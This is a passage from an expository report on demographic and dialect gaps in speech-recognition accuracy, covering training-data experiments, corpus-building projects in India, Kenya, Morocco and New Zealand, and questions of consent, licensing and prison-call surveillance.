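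These results don't show that the gap stayed the same in the other six sets. With only 16 recognisers, the correlation between release date and gap has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate improvement could go undetected. Measuring the gap by the worst-served accent also makes it larger than most speakers with an accent would experience. The study's evidence of sudden setbacks is stronger. On one set of sentences, the error rate for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, from Uganda, was 65 points higher with MMS, which Meta built to cover many more languages, than with a version of Whisper. Setbacks for standard accents were much smaller.

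If all the constants in Rolf's formula were the same for every accent, enlarging the training data while keeping each accent's share the same should have narrowed these gaps. The new data may have included little accented speech, or the accents may have a higher minimum error. Developers may also have overlooked the setbacks, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the technical reports for these recognisers used a dataset designed to include varied accents.

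Speech recognition of AAL shows a similar pattern. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) tested five models on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American interviewees. It measured the effects of leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and of shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test". Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while shortening a word mostly caused errors in that word. When a speaker did both, the effects added up, with no sign that they made each other worse. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors linked to each feature didn't consistently shrink.

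Some gaps are much smaller. In *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, Jimenez and Kern (2026) uploaded recordings of 278 speakers from seven countries and compared YouTube's automatic captions with human transcripts. The word error rate was 16 per cent for Puerto Ricans, 18 for Mexicans, 20 for Peruvians, 22 for Chileans, Colombians and Venezuelans, and 24 for Argentinians. It was 20 per cent for women and 21 for men, a difference that wasn't significant. The errors matter beyond YouTube because YODAS v3 takes most of its transcripts from these captions.

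The ranking of countries is less reliable than it looks. The Puerto Rican sample was five women. The Mexican speakers were giving TEDx talks, while most of the other speakers were reading scripted sentences. Loudness predicted errors much better than country did, and once Jimenez and Kern included it in their statistical model, no country differed significantly from Mexico. Loudness may depend on how a person speaks, but it also depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker.

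### Other explanations for the gaps

Recording quality could also explain part of the gap in Koenecke's study. Princeville had the highest error rate, and researchers had recorded its interviews on tape. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, ran Whisper on those interviews and on a professionally recorded documentary about the same town. Whisper's word error rate was 56 per cent on the tapes, 29 per cent on the documentary, and 25 to 27 per cent on digital recordings of Black speakers in two places in Georgia.

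The comparison uses only 316 utterances from the film. Film-makers also tend to keep the clearest speakers, and the film is on YouTube, so it may have been in Whisper's training data. But the 27-point gap is so large that tape noise probably accounts for some of it. The test with identical phrases can't rule this out, because the Black and white speakers' recordings came from different projects. Tape noise is a less likely explanation for Mojarad and Tang's results, since they compared speech with and without each feature in a single collection.

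Transcription rules also affect the score. Swiss German has no standard spelling, so transcribers write it in Standard German. A recogniser then has to translate, and a correct translation counts as wrong in the WER if the transcriber chose other words. In Jimenez and Kern's main figures, a wrong capital letter counts as an error. A recogniser that leaves out a repeated phrase scores worse if the human transcript includes it, even though the meaning is the same, so the score will understate how well the recogniser understands people who often repeat themselves.

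Group averages can hide large differences within a group. In Koenecke's study, the WER was 41 per cent for Black men and 30 per cent for Black women, and the men used more AAL features. With the same recognisers, the racial gap would have almost disappeared if all the Black speakers had come from Rochester, and would have been larger if they had all come from Princeville.

The people a system is tested on may also differ from those who need it most. Mei, Choi and colleagues argue in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* that standard audits can hide harm to marginalised groups. They give the example of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, who depend on speech recognition more than most people.

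### Experiments that change the mix

In French television and radio recordings, women make up about a third of the speakers and less than a quarter of the speaking time. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019), in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, found that a speech recogniser trained on such recordings made more errors on women's speech. The average word error rate was 42.9 per cent for women and 34.3 per cent for men, according to a 2022 review, *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* The gap was smaller for people used to speaking in the media. Women and men also had different roles in the programmes, so the study couldn't show that the shortage of women's speech caused the gap.

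Two years later, the same researchers trained speech recognisers from scratch on LibriSpeech, a corpus of volunteers' audiobook recordings, varying the proportion of books read by women (*Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2021).

| Training set | Books | WER, women | WER, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men only | 2,671 | 14.7% | 9.1% |
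| 30% women | 3,816 | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| 50% women | 3,816 | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| 70% women | 3,816 | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Women only | 2,671 | 10.9% | 12.7% |

When women read between 30 and 70 per cent of the books in the training set, their share made no significant difference to the overall error rate, although women did significantly worse than men at 30 per cent. Leaving out one gender completely had a clearer effect. Women's error rate was 3.8 points higher with the men-only training set than with the women-only set of the same size, and men's was 3.6 points higher with the women-only set. This is what we would expect from Rolf's formula if the 1,145 books read by women in the 30 per cent set were enough to learn most of what distinguishes women's voices.

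Garnerin and colleagues also built two training sets, each half women and half men, with different readers. Models trained on them had overall error rates of 9.3 and 7.7 per cent, a significant difference. Changing the readers therefore mattered at least as much as changing the gender balance.

In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small version of Whisper (continued its training on a smaller set of recordings), using 11 LibriSpeech mixes that ranged from no women to all women. The error rate for women did not fall steadily as their share of the recordings rose. It was 8.5 per cent with no women in the mix, 7.5 per cent with 70 per cent women, 9.6 per cent with 80 per cent and 7.6 per cent with women only.

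ElGhazaly and colleagues suggest that training data with 60 to 70 per cent women gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but this result seems more likely to be due to chance. The overall error rates of the 11 models differ by at most 2.4 points, not much more than the difference Garnerin and colleagues got by swapping readers, and the test had only 33 speakers. Whisper had also already learned from 680,000 hours of speech, presumably from many women, so leaving women out of a short final stage of training doesn't show what would happen if they had been missing from the start.

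Experiments outside speech have found that a group's share of the training data affects a model's accuracy for some groups but not others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models for medical images and online comments, among other tasks, while varying one group's share of the data from 0 to 100 per cent. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

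Alloula and colleagues found that neither a group's initial error rate nor its scarcity in the earlier training data reliably predicted whether more of its data would help. A better predictor was how differently the model represented the groups internally before fine-tuning. If the model already represented two groups' examples similarly, data from either group would work for both. By analogy, gender balance could matter little in LibriSpeech while a missing dialect matters a lot, but the study didn't test speech.

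### Experiments that add the missing speech

Adding speech from a group that a recogniser transcribes poorly usually helps. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes fine-tuning a recogniser on a corpus built using software that detects AAL in audio. The word error rate for AAL fell by 7.7 per cent and the gap with other speakers by 38.9 per cent, both relative to their starting values, so more than half of the gap remained. If the rate for other speakers stayed the same, those figures fit a fall from, say, 20 to 18.5 per cent for AAL speakers, against 16 per cent for everyone else.

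In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon looked for the groups of speakers that a recogniser served worst, then tried to improve its accuracy for them. They grouped speakers either by geographic and demographic information or by automatically clustering similar voices. Using more training speech from the under-represented groups narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups without reducing overall accuracy. Clustering suits platform data because it needs no speaker metadata.

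Fine-tuning produced a larger gain for Swiss German. D'Intino and Hutter (2025), in *Advancing STT for Low-Resource Real-World Speech*, fine-tuned versions of Whisper on 230 hours of Swiss radio and television. The smallest version's WER fell from 37.4 to 25.0 per cent, and the best version's fell by about a fifth, to 17.1 per cent. Recognition also improved for stations that supplied no training data, so the models had learned more than the voices of particular presenters.

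The kind of speech mattered as well as the amount. When D'Intino and Hutter fine-tuned the medium-sized Whisper only on an older Swiss corpus of short, quiet, scripted sentences, its WER on broadcasts rose from 27.2 to 31.4 per cent. Fine-tuning on the broadcasts alone lowered it to 19.7 per cent, although both corpora contain Swiss German speakers and the older one has more hours.

Fine-tuning can also fit a model too closely to one corpus. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov fine-tuned Whisper on part of the Corpus of Regional African American Language and reduced its average WER on the rest from 34 to 27 per cent. The same fine-tuning raised its WER on the Princeville documentary, which also features AAL speakers, from 29 to 82 per cent, perhaps because the model had adapted to the recording conditions of the corpus.

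A model trained on equal amounts of data from each group may still perform better for some groups than others. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which researchers balanced the training data across dialects, but the recogniser still did better on some dialects than others. Some dialects may need more data than others to reach the same accuracy, a possibility that Rolf's formula allows.

The remaining errors can affect decisions about people. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that assesses tutors by classifying what they say to students. Black tutors' teaching talk was of higher quality than white tutors' when judged from human transcripts. That advantage disappeared when a speech recogniser produced the transcripts, because it made more errors on Black tutors' speech. Fine-tuning the recogniser on Black speakers reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

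### Moderation of written AAL

Moderation classifiers learn from posts that people have labelled offensive or acceptable, and some are biased against a dialect because of those labels. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that labellers in widely used datasets were more likely to mark tweets in AAL as offensive. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as tweets by other people. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that it was probably in AAL.

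In this case, adding more AAL posts with the same kind of labels would reinforce the classifier's mistake. The fix is to have people who know the dialect relabel the posts.

The 2019 result concerns classifiers that are now old, so it can't show how often current moderation systems make this error. Most of the newer corpus filters that Deas and colleagues tested disfavoured AAL, but errors in identifying AAL make that result uncertain. The experiments by Alloula and colleagues included a toxic-comment classifier, but its dataset labels the identities mentioned in a comment, not the writer's dialect. A fair test of a current system would need posts by known AAL speakers, labelled by other AAL speakers.

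When moderation software wrongly takes down people's posts, those people can also be missing from later corpora, because collectors can't gather the posts.

### Whether bad recognition drives speakers away

Some researchers worry that poor performance leads to worse performance. If a recogniser makes many errors on a dialect, people who speak it may stop using the product. If the company then trains the next version on its users' recordings, which now include less of the dialect, the new version could make even more errors.

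Suppose that 100 of a product's 1,000 users speak the dialect. With each new version, 30 per cent of the dialect speakers and 10 per cent of the other users leave, and nobody joins. After three new versions, 34 dialect speakers and 656 others remain, so the dialect's share has fallen from 10 to 5 per cent. With the constants in the earlier example, the part of the error that depends on the dialect's own data has grown by about half. If enough new dialect speakers join each year, though, their recordings could increase even while their share falls, and the recogniser could improve for them.

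Mojarad and Tang cite a 2021 study in which African Americans said that speech recognition errors made them feel "othered" and that the technology wasn't made for them. They also changed how they spoke in order to be understood. Their recordings would then contain less of their dialect even if they kept using the product, as with people who change their accents after being mocked online.

There is much less evidence that they leave. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans about voice chatbots that infer traits such as gender or ethnicity. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 43 per cent were strongly concerned about this, compared with 8 per cent of daily users. Overall, 44 per cent said they would avoid such systems. These answers are about privacy rather than errors, and they describe what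 people expect to do. Some non-users may also have avoided chatbots because of such concerns.

Khanna and Li predict a similar cycle for whole languages, in which a weak presence online speeds up a language's decline offline. But they compare languages at a single point in time, which can't show whether either one leads to the other.

The cycle is easier to believe if it doesn't depend on speakers leaving the platform. When corpus builders filter clips with a speech recogniser that performs badly on a dialect, they lose much of that dialect even though its speakers keep posting. A recogniser trained on the remaining clips will probably perform badly on the dialect too, and somebody may then use it to filter the next corpus.

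If either cycle were strong and common, gaps should widen steadily from one generation of recognisers to the next. Metzger and colleagues found that the gaps rose and fell, and narrowed in two sets of recordings. This is weak evidence against a strong cycle, because the 16 recognisers came from different organisations and most weren't successors to one another. A company with several years of records could test the first cycle by checking whether users whose speech its recogniser often got wrong left sooner than others. Builders could test the filtering cycle by training one recogniser on the filtered clips and another on all of them, then comparing their errors on the dialect.

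## Recording the speakers whom platforms miss

A woman who has only a basic phone can still be included in a corpus if someone records her on a better one. Corpus builders who recruit speakers can choose whom to ask, and they can write down each speaker's age and home town instead of guessing. But recruiting speakers takes more work than downloading speech, and those who agree are still mostly young.

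### Volunteers online

Volunteers record the speech in Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation project, by reading sentences aloud on a web page. Other volunteers listen to each recording, which counts as valid once two of them approve it. Mozilla releases the recordings under CC-0, a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose.

Volunteers don't have to post anything in public under their own name, but they need a device, a connection, free time and the ability to read the sentence. In *Mind the data gap(s)*, Markl (2022) examined version 7.0 of the English collection, which had 2,015 hours of approved speech from more than 75,000 people. Men made up 45 per cent of the speakers and women 15 per cent, and the gender of the rest was not listed. Only 15 per cent were under 19 or over 50. About half the recordings had no accent label, and most of the rest were labelled American or English.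 Markl suggests that some people stay away because they have been told their English isn't "good" English, and that others don't want their voices in the technology.

The Pashto collection shows how much participation depends on who hears about a project. *Pashto Common Voice* (Rahman and ur Rehman, 2026) describes how organisers translated more than 1,200 pieces of website text into Pashto, then gathered sentences from Wikipedia and other sources. One contributor wrote sentences containing four consonants that people often drop when typing because Arabic and Persian keyboards lack them. In March 2024, a year after the launch, the collection had nine speakers and two hours of speech. Then the Pashto service of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, covered the project. By June there were 971 speakers and 76 hours. Growth slowed after that, and the September 2025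 release had 1,483 speakers and 147 hours.

Thirty-seven per cent of contributors were in their twenties, 15 per cent in their thirties, 15 per cent in their forties and 7 per cent in their teens. The remaining quarter were older or gave no age. Because 98 per cent of speakers didn't report their gender, nobody can tell how many women took part. Most contributors lived in the diaspora, so the corpus probably has too much of the northern dialect. The organisers recruited volunteers by promising speech technology for people who can't read, but those people couldn't record the sentences themselves.

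The recordings produced a better model, at least for read speech. Rahman and ur Rehman fine-tuned the base version of Whisper on 4,693 clips and got a WER of 13.4 per cent on Common Voice's Pashto test clips. They compare this with 99.0 per cent for the original model, but that figure comes from a different test set. On the Common Voice test clips, the WER was 93.5 per cent after the first 100 training steps, so the gain is probably real, though it may not carry over to conversation. Another team measured 47.3 per cent for the original model on naturally occurring Pashto, which shows how much the WER depends on the choice of recordings.

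Recruiting through social media can also reproduce the skew of platform data. To build a corpus of Moroccan Tamazight, Chadi, Ait El Arbi and colleagues (2026, *TutlAit v1*) advertised on LinkedIn and Instagram to speakers of the country's three main varieties. The Rif variety accounts for about 13 per cent of Tamazight speakers in Morocco's 2024 census, but for only three minutes of the corpus's 20.9 hours. Part of the corpus came from films and television, so recruitment may not explain the whole gap. Volunteers who recorded speech also had to read a sentence in Modern Standard Arabic and say it in Tamazight, which excluded Tamazight speakers who can't read Arabic.

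### Pictures and districts in India

Vaani, a project of the Indian Institute of Science, its technology park and Google DeepMind, recruited speakers by location instead of waiting for volunteers. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that local coordinators travelled to several locations in each of 165 districts, signed people up and helped them record with a phone app. Speakers had to be native to the postcode they gave, and coordinators checked this against identity documents.

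Each speaker looked at a series of pictures, some taken in their own district, and said whatever came to mind in the language they use at home. This works for people who can't read and for languages that have no script. The target for most districts was about 200 hours of speech, and nobody could contribute more than 15 minutes, so those districts each needed at least 800 people.

The project recorded 31,255 hours of speech from 158,441 speakers in 105 languages. Its rules called for equal numbers of speakers at every age from 20 to 70.

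| Age | Share under the rules | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 20% | 61.2% |
| 30 to 40 | 20% | 17.1% |
| 40 to 50 | 20% | 11.1% |
| 50 to 60 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 60 to 70 | 20% | 3.7% |
| Over 70 | 0% | 0.15% |

India is a young country, but people in their twenties are less than a third of its adults. The fieldwork was much more successful with women, who made up 52.8 per cent of the speakers, a far larger share than in Facebook's Indian survey. This may be because sex is easier to check than age. Reviewers of Vaani's recordings had to note whether they heard a man, a woman or a child, but nobody can reliably hear whether a speaker is 35 or 55.

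Vaani's speakers were also better educated than most Indians. About 34 per cent were graduates, and a few per cent more were postgraduates. That is well above the census figure for adults who had been to college but well below the figure in Facebook's survey, so going out to find people removed much of the skew but not all of it.

About 5,900 of the speakers were in their sixties. If they talked for as long as the average speaker, about 12 minutes, they recorded nearly 1,200 hours. But the project transcribed only about 6.5 per cent of its audio, which would leave 76 transcribed hours from this age group across dozens of languages.

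Language coverage is uneven too. Hindi makes up nearly half the hours, while Paniya, one of the languages without a script that the picture prompts were meant to accommodate, has about four minutes. Vaani has reached only 165 of India's roughly 800 districts, so it lacks dialects spoken only in the rest.

Pulikodan and colleagues fine-tuned three existing models on Vaani's transcribed speech in six languages and report large improvements. For Hindi, Bengali, Kannada and Telugu, they also tested on corpora from other projects, which is good evidence that the models hadn't merely adapted to Vaani's recording conditions. For Bhojpuri and Chakma, they could test only on Vaani's recordings because no other public test set existed.

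A separate experiment shows why sampling by place matters. The team fine-tuned small versions of Whisper on Hindi from one state at a time, then tested each on the other states. The models tended to do better on nearby states than on distant ones, although all the speech was labelled Hindi.

None of these tests compares age groups, so they can't show whether recognition improved for older speakers. The project recorded each speaker's age but didn't release it with the clips. Outsiders may still be able to work it out, because the released details include how many years each speaker has lived in each place since birth, and these add up to an age. That would help an auditor, but a person's sex, postcode and history of moves might also be enough for a neighbour to identify the voice.

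### Paid speakers in Kenya

Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) paid speakers of Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali to record about 3,000 hours of speech for *AfriVoices-KE*. The speakers read aloud for about a quarter of it, and answered questions or commented on pictures for the rest. The project recruited through people the communities already knew and set quotas requiring equal numbers of men and women and at least 15 per cent of contributors from each of five age groups.

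The corpus has 4,677 contributors, of whom 48 per cent were men, 41 per cent women and 11 per cent of unrecorded gender. About 40 per cent have no recorded age. Among the others, 65 per cent were aged 18 to 29 and only 9 per cent were over 40, although the quotas required at least 45 per cent aged 40 and over. Of all contributors, 64 per cent had gone beyond secondary school, and 2.6 per cent, or about 120 people, had only primary schooling.

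Some speakers were missing because of choices the project made before it recruited anyone. It preferred dialects that people hear in the media, such as the Dholuo of Luo radio stations. All the Somali recordings are in the dialect on which the written standard is based. The Kalenjin recordings cover two dialect groups, which together account for 60 to 70 per cent of Kalenjin speakers. Such choices make a speech recogniser useful to more people sooner, but the speakers they leave out are often those already missing from radio and television.

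Wanzare and colleagues report no trained model, so whether the corpus has improved recognition in these languages is still unknown.

### Why the recruits are young and educated

The skew predates smartphones. Markl describes Switchboard-2, a set of American telephone conversations from the late 1990s whose makers recruited mainly through universities and personal contacts. Most of the speakers were students, and their average age was about 24. Students are easy to find, have time, and cost little to recruit. In the Kenyan project, students and unemployed people made up more than half the contributors.

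The equipment excludes people as well. The Kenyan app crashed, used a lot of data and didn't work reliably on older budget phones, and poor rural networks made uploading difficult. The app also accepted only recordings in which the voice was about 40 decibels above the background noise, or some 10,000 times as powerful, which is hard to achieve in a small house full of children. Of the recordings that reviewers rejected, 9.4 per cent had too many pauses or were too slow, which probably counts against older speakers.

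Vaani's quality rules may have had a similar effect. The project dropped any speaker who didn't have acceptable recordings for at least 40 pictures, with 10 to 20 seconds of speech on each, so someone who tired after 20 pictures would have been left out.

Distrust is also an obstacle. Many people in Kenya were uncomfortable sharing their identity and phone numbers, which the project needed in order to pay them. Some doubted its intentions, and many expected cash on the spot.

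Then there is money. Wanzare and colleagues published what they paid, in Kenyan shillings at about 130 to the dollar.

| Work | Payment |
|---|---|
| Speaking, per approved hour | 2,000 shillings ($16) |
| Transcribing, per hour | 5,000 shillings ($38) |
| Reviewing transcripts, per hour of review | 3,500 shillings ($27) |
| Signing up a Maasai or Somali speaker who completes an hour | 700 shillings ($5) |

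These rates make a targeted collection look affordable. If transcribers are paid per hour of audio, pay for speakers and transcribers would total about $48,000 for the 900 hours of dialect speech added in the earlier worked example, before travel, reviewing and staff. The same hours would cost much more in richer countries, where wages are higher.

Travel makes some speakers cost more to record than others. The project paid field workers for airtime, a room, a hall and meals, plus refreshments for participants. At the middle of its published rates, a one-day trip with an overnight stay and three meals costs 12,000 shillings, and refreshments add 200 per participant. If ten people each record an hour, the trip adds 1,400 shillings to the cost of each hour. If two do, it adds 6,200, three times what the speaker earns. A coordinator paid a flat rate per recruit therefore has an incentive to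 visit a college instead of a remote village.

Paying more for speakers who fill an empty quota would change that incentive. Refusing further recordings from groups that are already full would also work, but the corpus would be much smaller. Cutting every age group in Vaani to the size of its 60-to-70 group, for example, would leave about 30,000 of its 158,441 speakers. For training a recogniser, it would make more sense to keep the extra young speakers and spend the next round of funding on older ones.

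### Who decides what to record

Recruiting more speakers doesn't give them any say in what happens to the recordings. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by Google and the University of Western Australia that tries to share some of those decisions with speakers. Around 80 per cent of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak Aboriginal English. It has its own grammar and vocabulary, including the tag "unna" at the end of a sentence, and no agreed spelling.

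An Indigenous team first collected more than 100 hours of YouTube videos so that the project could write rules for transcribers. The table shows some of the subjects.

| Subject | Videos | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and culture | 203 | 23.6 |
| Education | 90 | 14.4 |
| Film and animation | 30 | 7.8 |
| News and politics | 42 | 6.3 |
| Health | 26 | 2.5 |
| Comedy | 29 | 2.2 |
| Gaming | 0 | 0 |

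Hutchinson and colleagues counted speakers only if they used at least two features that distinguish Aboriginal English from standard Australian English, so people who speak a lighter variety may be missing. They also warn that the videos don't represent how people talk in private messages. They used the videos to decide, for example, that transcribers should keep words from ancestral languages and add a translation.

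For the new recordings, an Indigenous-owned consultancy created picture prompts, and speakers could record at home. Linguists on the team had previously used yarning, an Indigenous form of storytelling and conversation that brings out very natural speech. Yarning also brings out stories of dispossession, trauma and suicide, which the team didn't want in a corpus that Google would use and might publish. Indigenous researchers will also check every recording and erase anything culturally unsafe. Because of these choices, made by people from the community, the corpus will contain less speech about what matters most to the speakers.

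Google paid for the project and chose its goal, and Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this kept Indigenous people from having full control. The published account covers the design but gives no results for a speech recogniser.

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster and technology organisation that belongs to Māori iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, controls both its recordings and what they are used for. Its archive holds about 1,000 hours of Māori speech recorded over more than 30 years, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Contributors keep ownership of the recordings they give, and Te Hiku builds its models only from material that people have agreed to share.

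Te Hiku also recruited speakers in the opposite order from most projects. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how it recorded elders first, because it most wanted to transcribe their speech. That didn't produce enough data, so it ran a campaign to add children, middle-aged people and second-language learners. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which gave more than 300 hours of labelled speech.

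Citing *Time* magazine, Cleary (2024) reports in *Future-proofing te reo with data science* that the resulting recogniser is 92 per cent accurate and does better than attempts by large technology companies. The comparison is hard to judge without details of the test, and it doesn't show how much of the success came from community control. Te Hiku also had a radio archive, public trust and money. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch ‘Rongo’ To Support The Correct Pronunciation* reports that the New Zealand government awarded it $13 million over seven years to build language tools. Few small language communities have any of these advantages, though Te Hiku intends its platform to help others build their own tools.

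### When being understood is dangerous

Some people may be better off if software can't recognize their speech. Markl gives the example of software that American prisons use to monitor calls between prisoners and their families, friends and lawyers. A more diverse speech corpus would make that software more accurate for the groups whose speech it now gets wrong, which would make it easier for the authorities to harm them.

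By a rough calculation, recognising Black speakers as accurately as white speakers could nearly double the number of Black prisoners' phrases that monitoring software picks up. Suppose the software raises an alert when it recognises a particular three-word phrase. At the average error rates that Koenecke and colleagues measured, it gets 65 per cent of Black speakers' words right and 81 per cent of white speakers'. If errors fall at random, it catches the phrase 27 per cent of the time when a Black speaker says it and 53 per cent of the time when a white speaker does.

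Poor speech recognition can hurt prisoners too, because a misheard word can make an innocent call look suspicious. Better recognition would reduce those mistakes but also expose more of what people said. Which effect matters more depends on what officials do with the transcripts, and prisoners have little influence over that.

Since Markl wrote, Securus, a prison telephone company, has built an AI model from years of prisoners' calls and messages and uses it to look for planned crimes, according to 10News. *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) reported in July on a LEO Technologies product that identifies who is talking. *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers in AI surveillance* (Kimery, 2026) reported in October that the US immigration agency wanted a system to identify detainees and the people they call. Developers can use the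 same recordings to train both voice identification software and transcription software.

Prison calls are also a large collection of speech from people who have little chance to post anything online. Recording them probably reaches missing speakers very well, but coverage can't be the only test of a corpus. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI model from Securus aims to expand phone call monitoring* points out that prisoners know Securus records their calls but probably don't know that it may train AI on them. They pay for the calls and often have no other way to talk to their families.

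### Consent, licences and refusal

The projects in India, Kenya, Morocco and Australia all ask speakers for permission, but a speaker who agrees to a recording can't foresee everything people will do with it. Contributors to the Moroccan project can ask it to delete their recordings, and it then leaves them out of its releases. It can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

One person's consent also affects other people. A recogniser trained on a few hundred speakers of a dialect will, by design, also transcribe the speech of thousands who never consented. One person interviewed by The Spinoff called individual ownership of data "a very Pākehā" (New Zealand European) idea and said that information about a family or tribe belongs to the group. On that view, a community should decide together whether to consent.

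Licences are one way to put such a decision into practice. Te Hiku's *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence bans uses such as surveillance and discrimination. RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, has published conditions for work with Te Hiku that rule out any reuse beyond what the parties agreed. The Kenyan corpus also bans surveillance, but its CC BY licence lets anyone reuse the recordings for any purpose if they give credit, so it is doubtful that the ban could be enforced. With a request form, the project at least knows who has the data.

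Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Redefines How AI Data Is Created* (2025) announced a platform where communities can set terms for their datasets and sell them. Mozilla says that the existing Common Voice datasets, which volunteers contributed, will stay under CC-0, so a surveillance company and a charity for blind people may both freely use the Pashto recordings.

A licence works best when nobody else has the recordings. A company that wants to transcribe Māori has few other sources of good data, so Te Hiku can hinder it by refusing access. Securus already has Black prisoners' calls, so it can improve its software for them without a community's corpus. Protecting these prisoners would take a law or a contract that limits what prison telephone companies may do.

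Markl argues that refusing to build a dataset, or to share one, is sometimes the best choice. Corpus builders should also expect some individuals to refuse to be recorded, for good reasons. The finished corpus won't show whether a missing person declined or was never asked, so builders could publish how many people in each group they approached and how many declined. They could then spend their travel money on reaching people nobody had asked, without pressing those who had refused.
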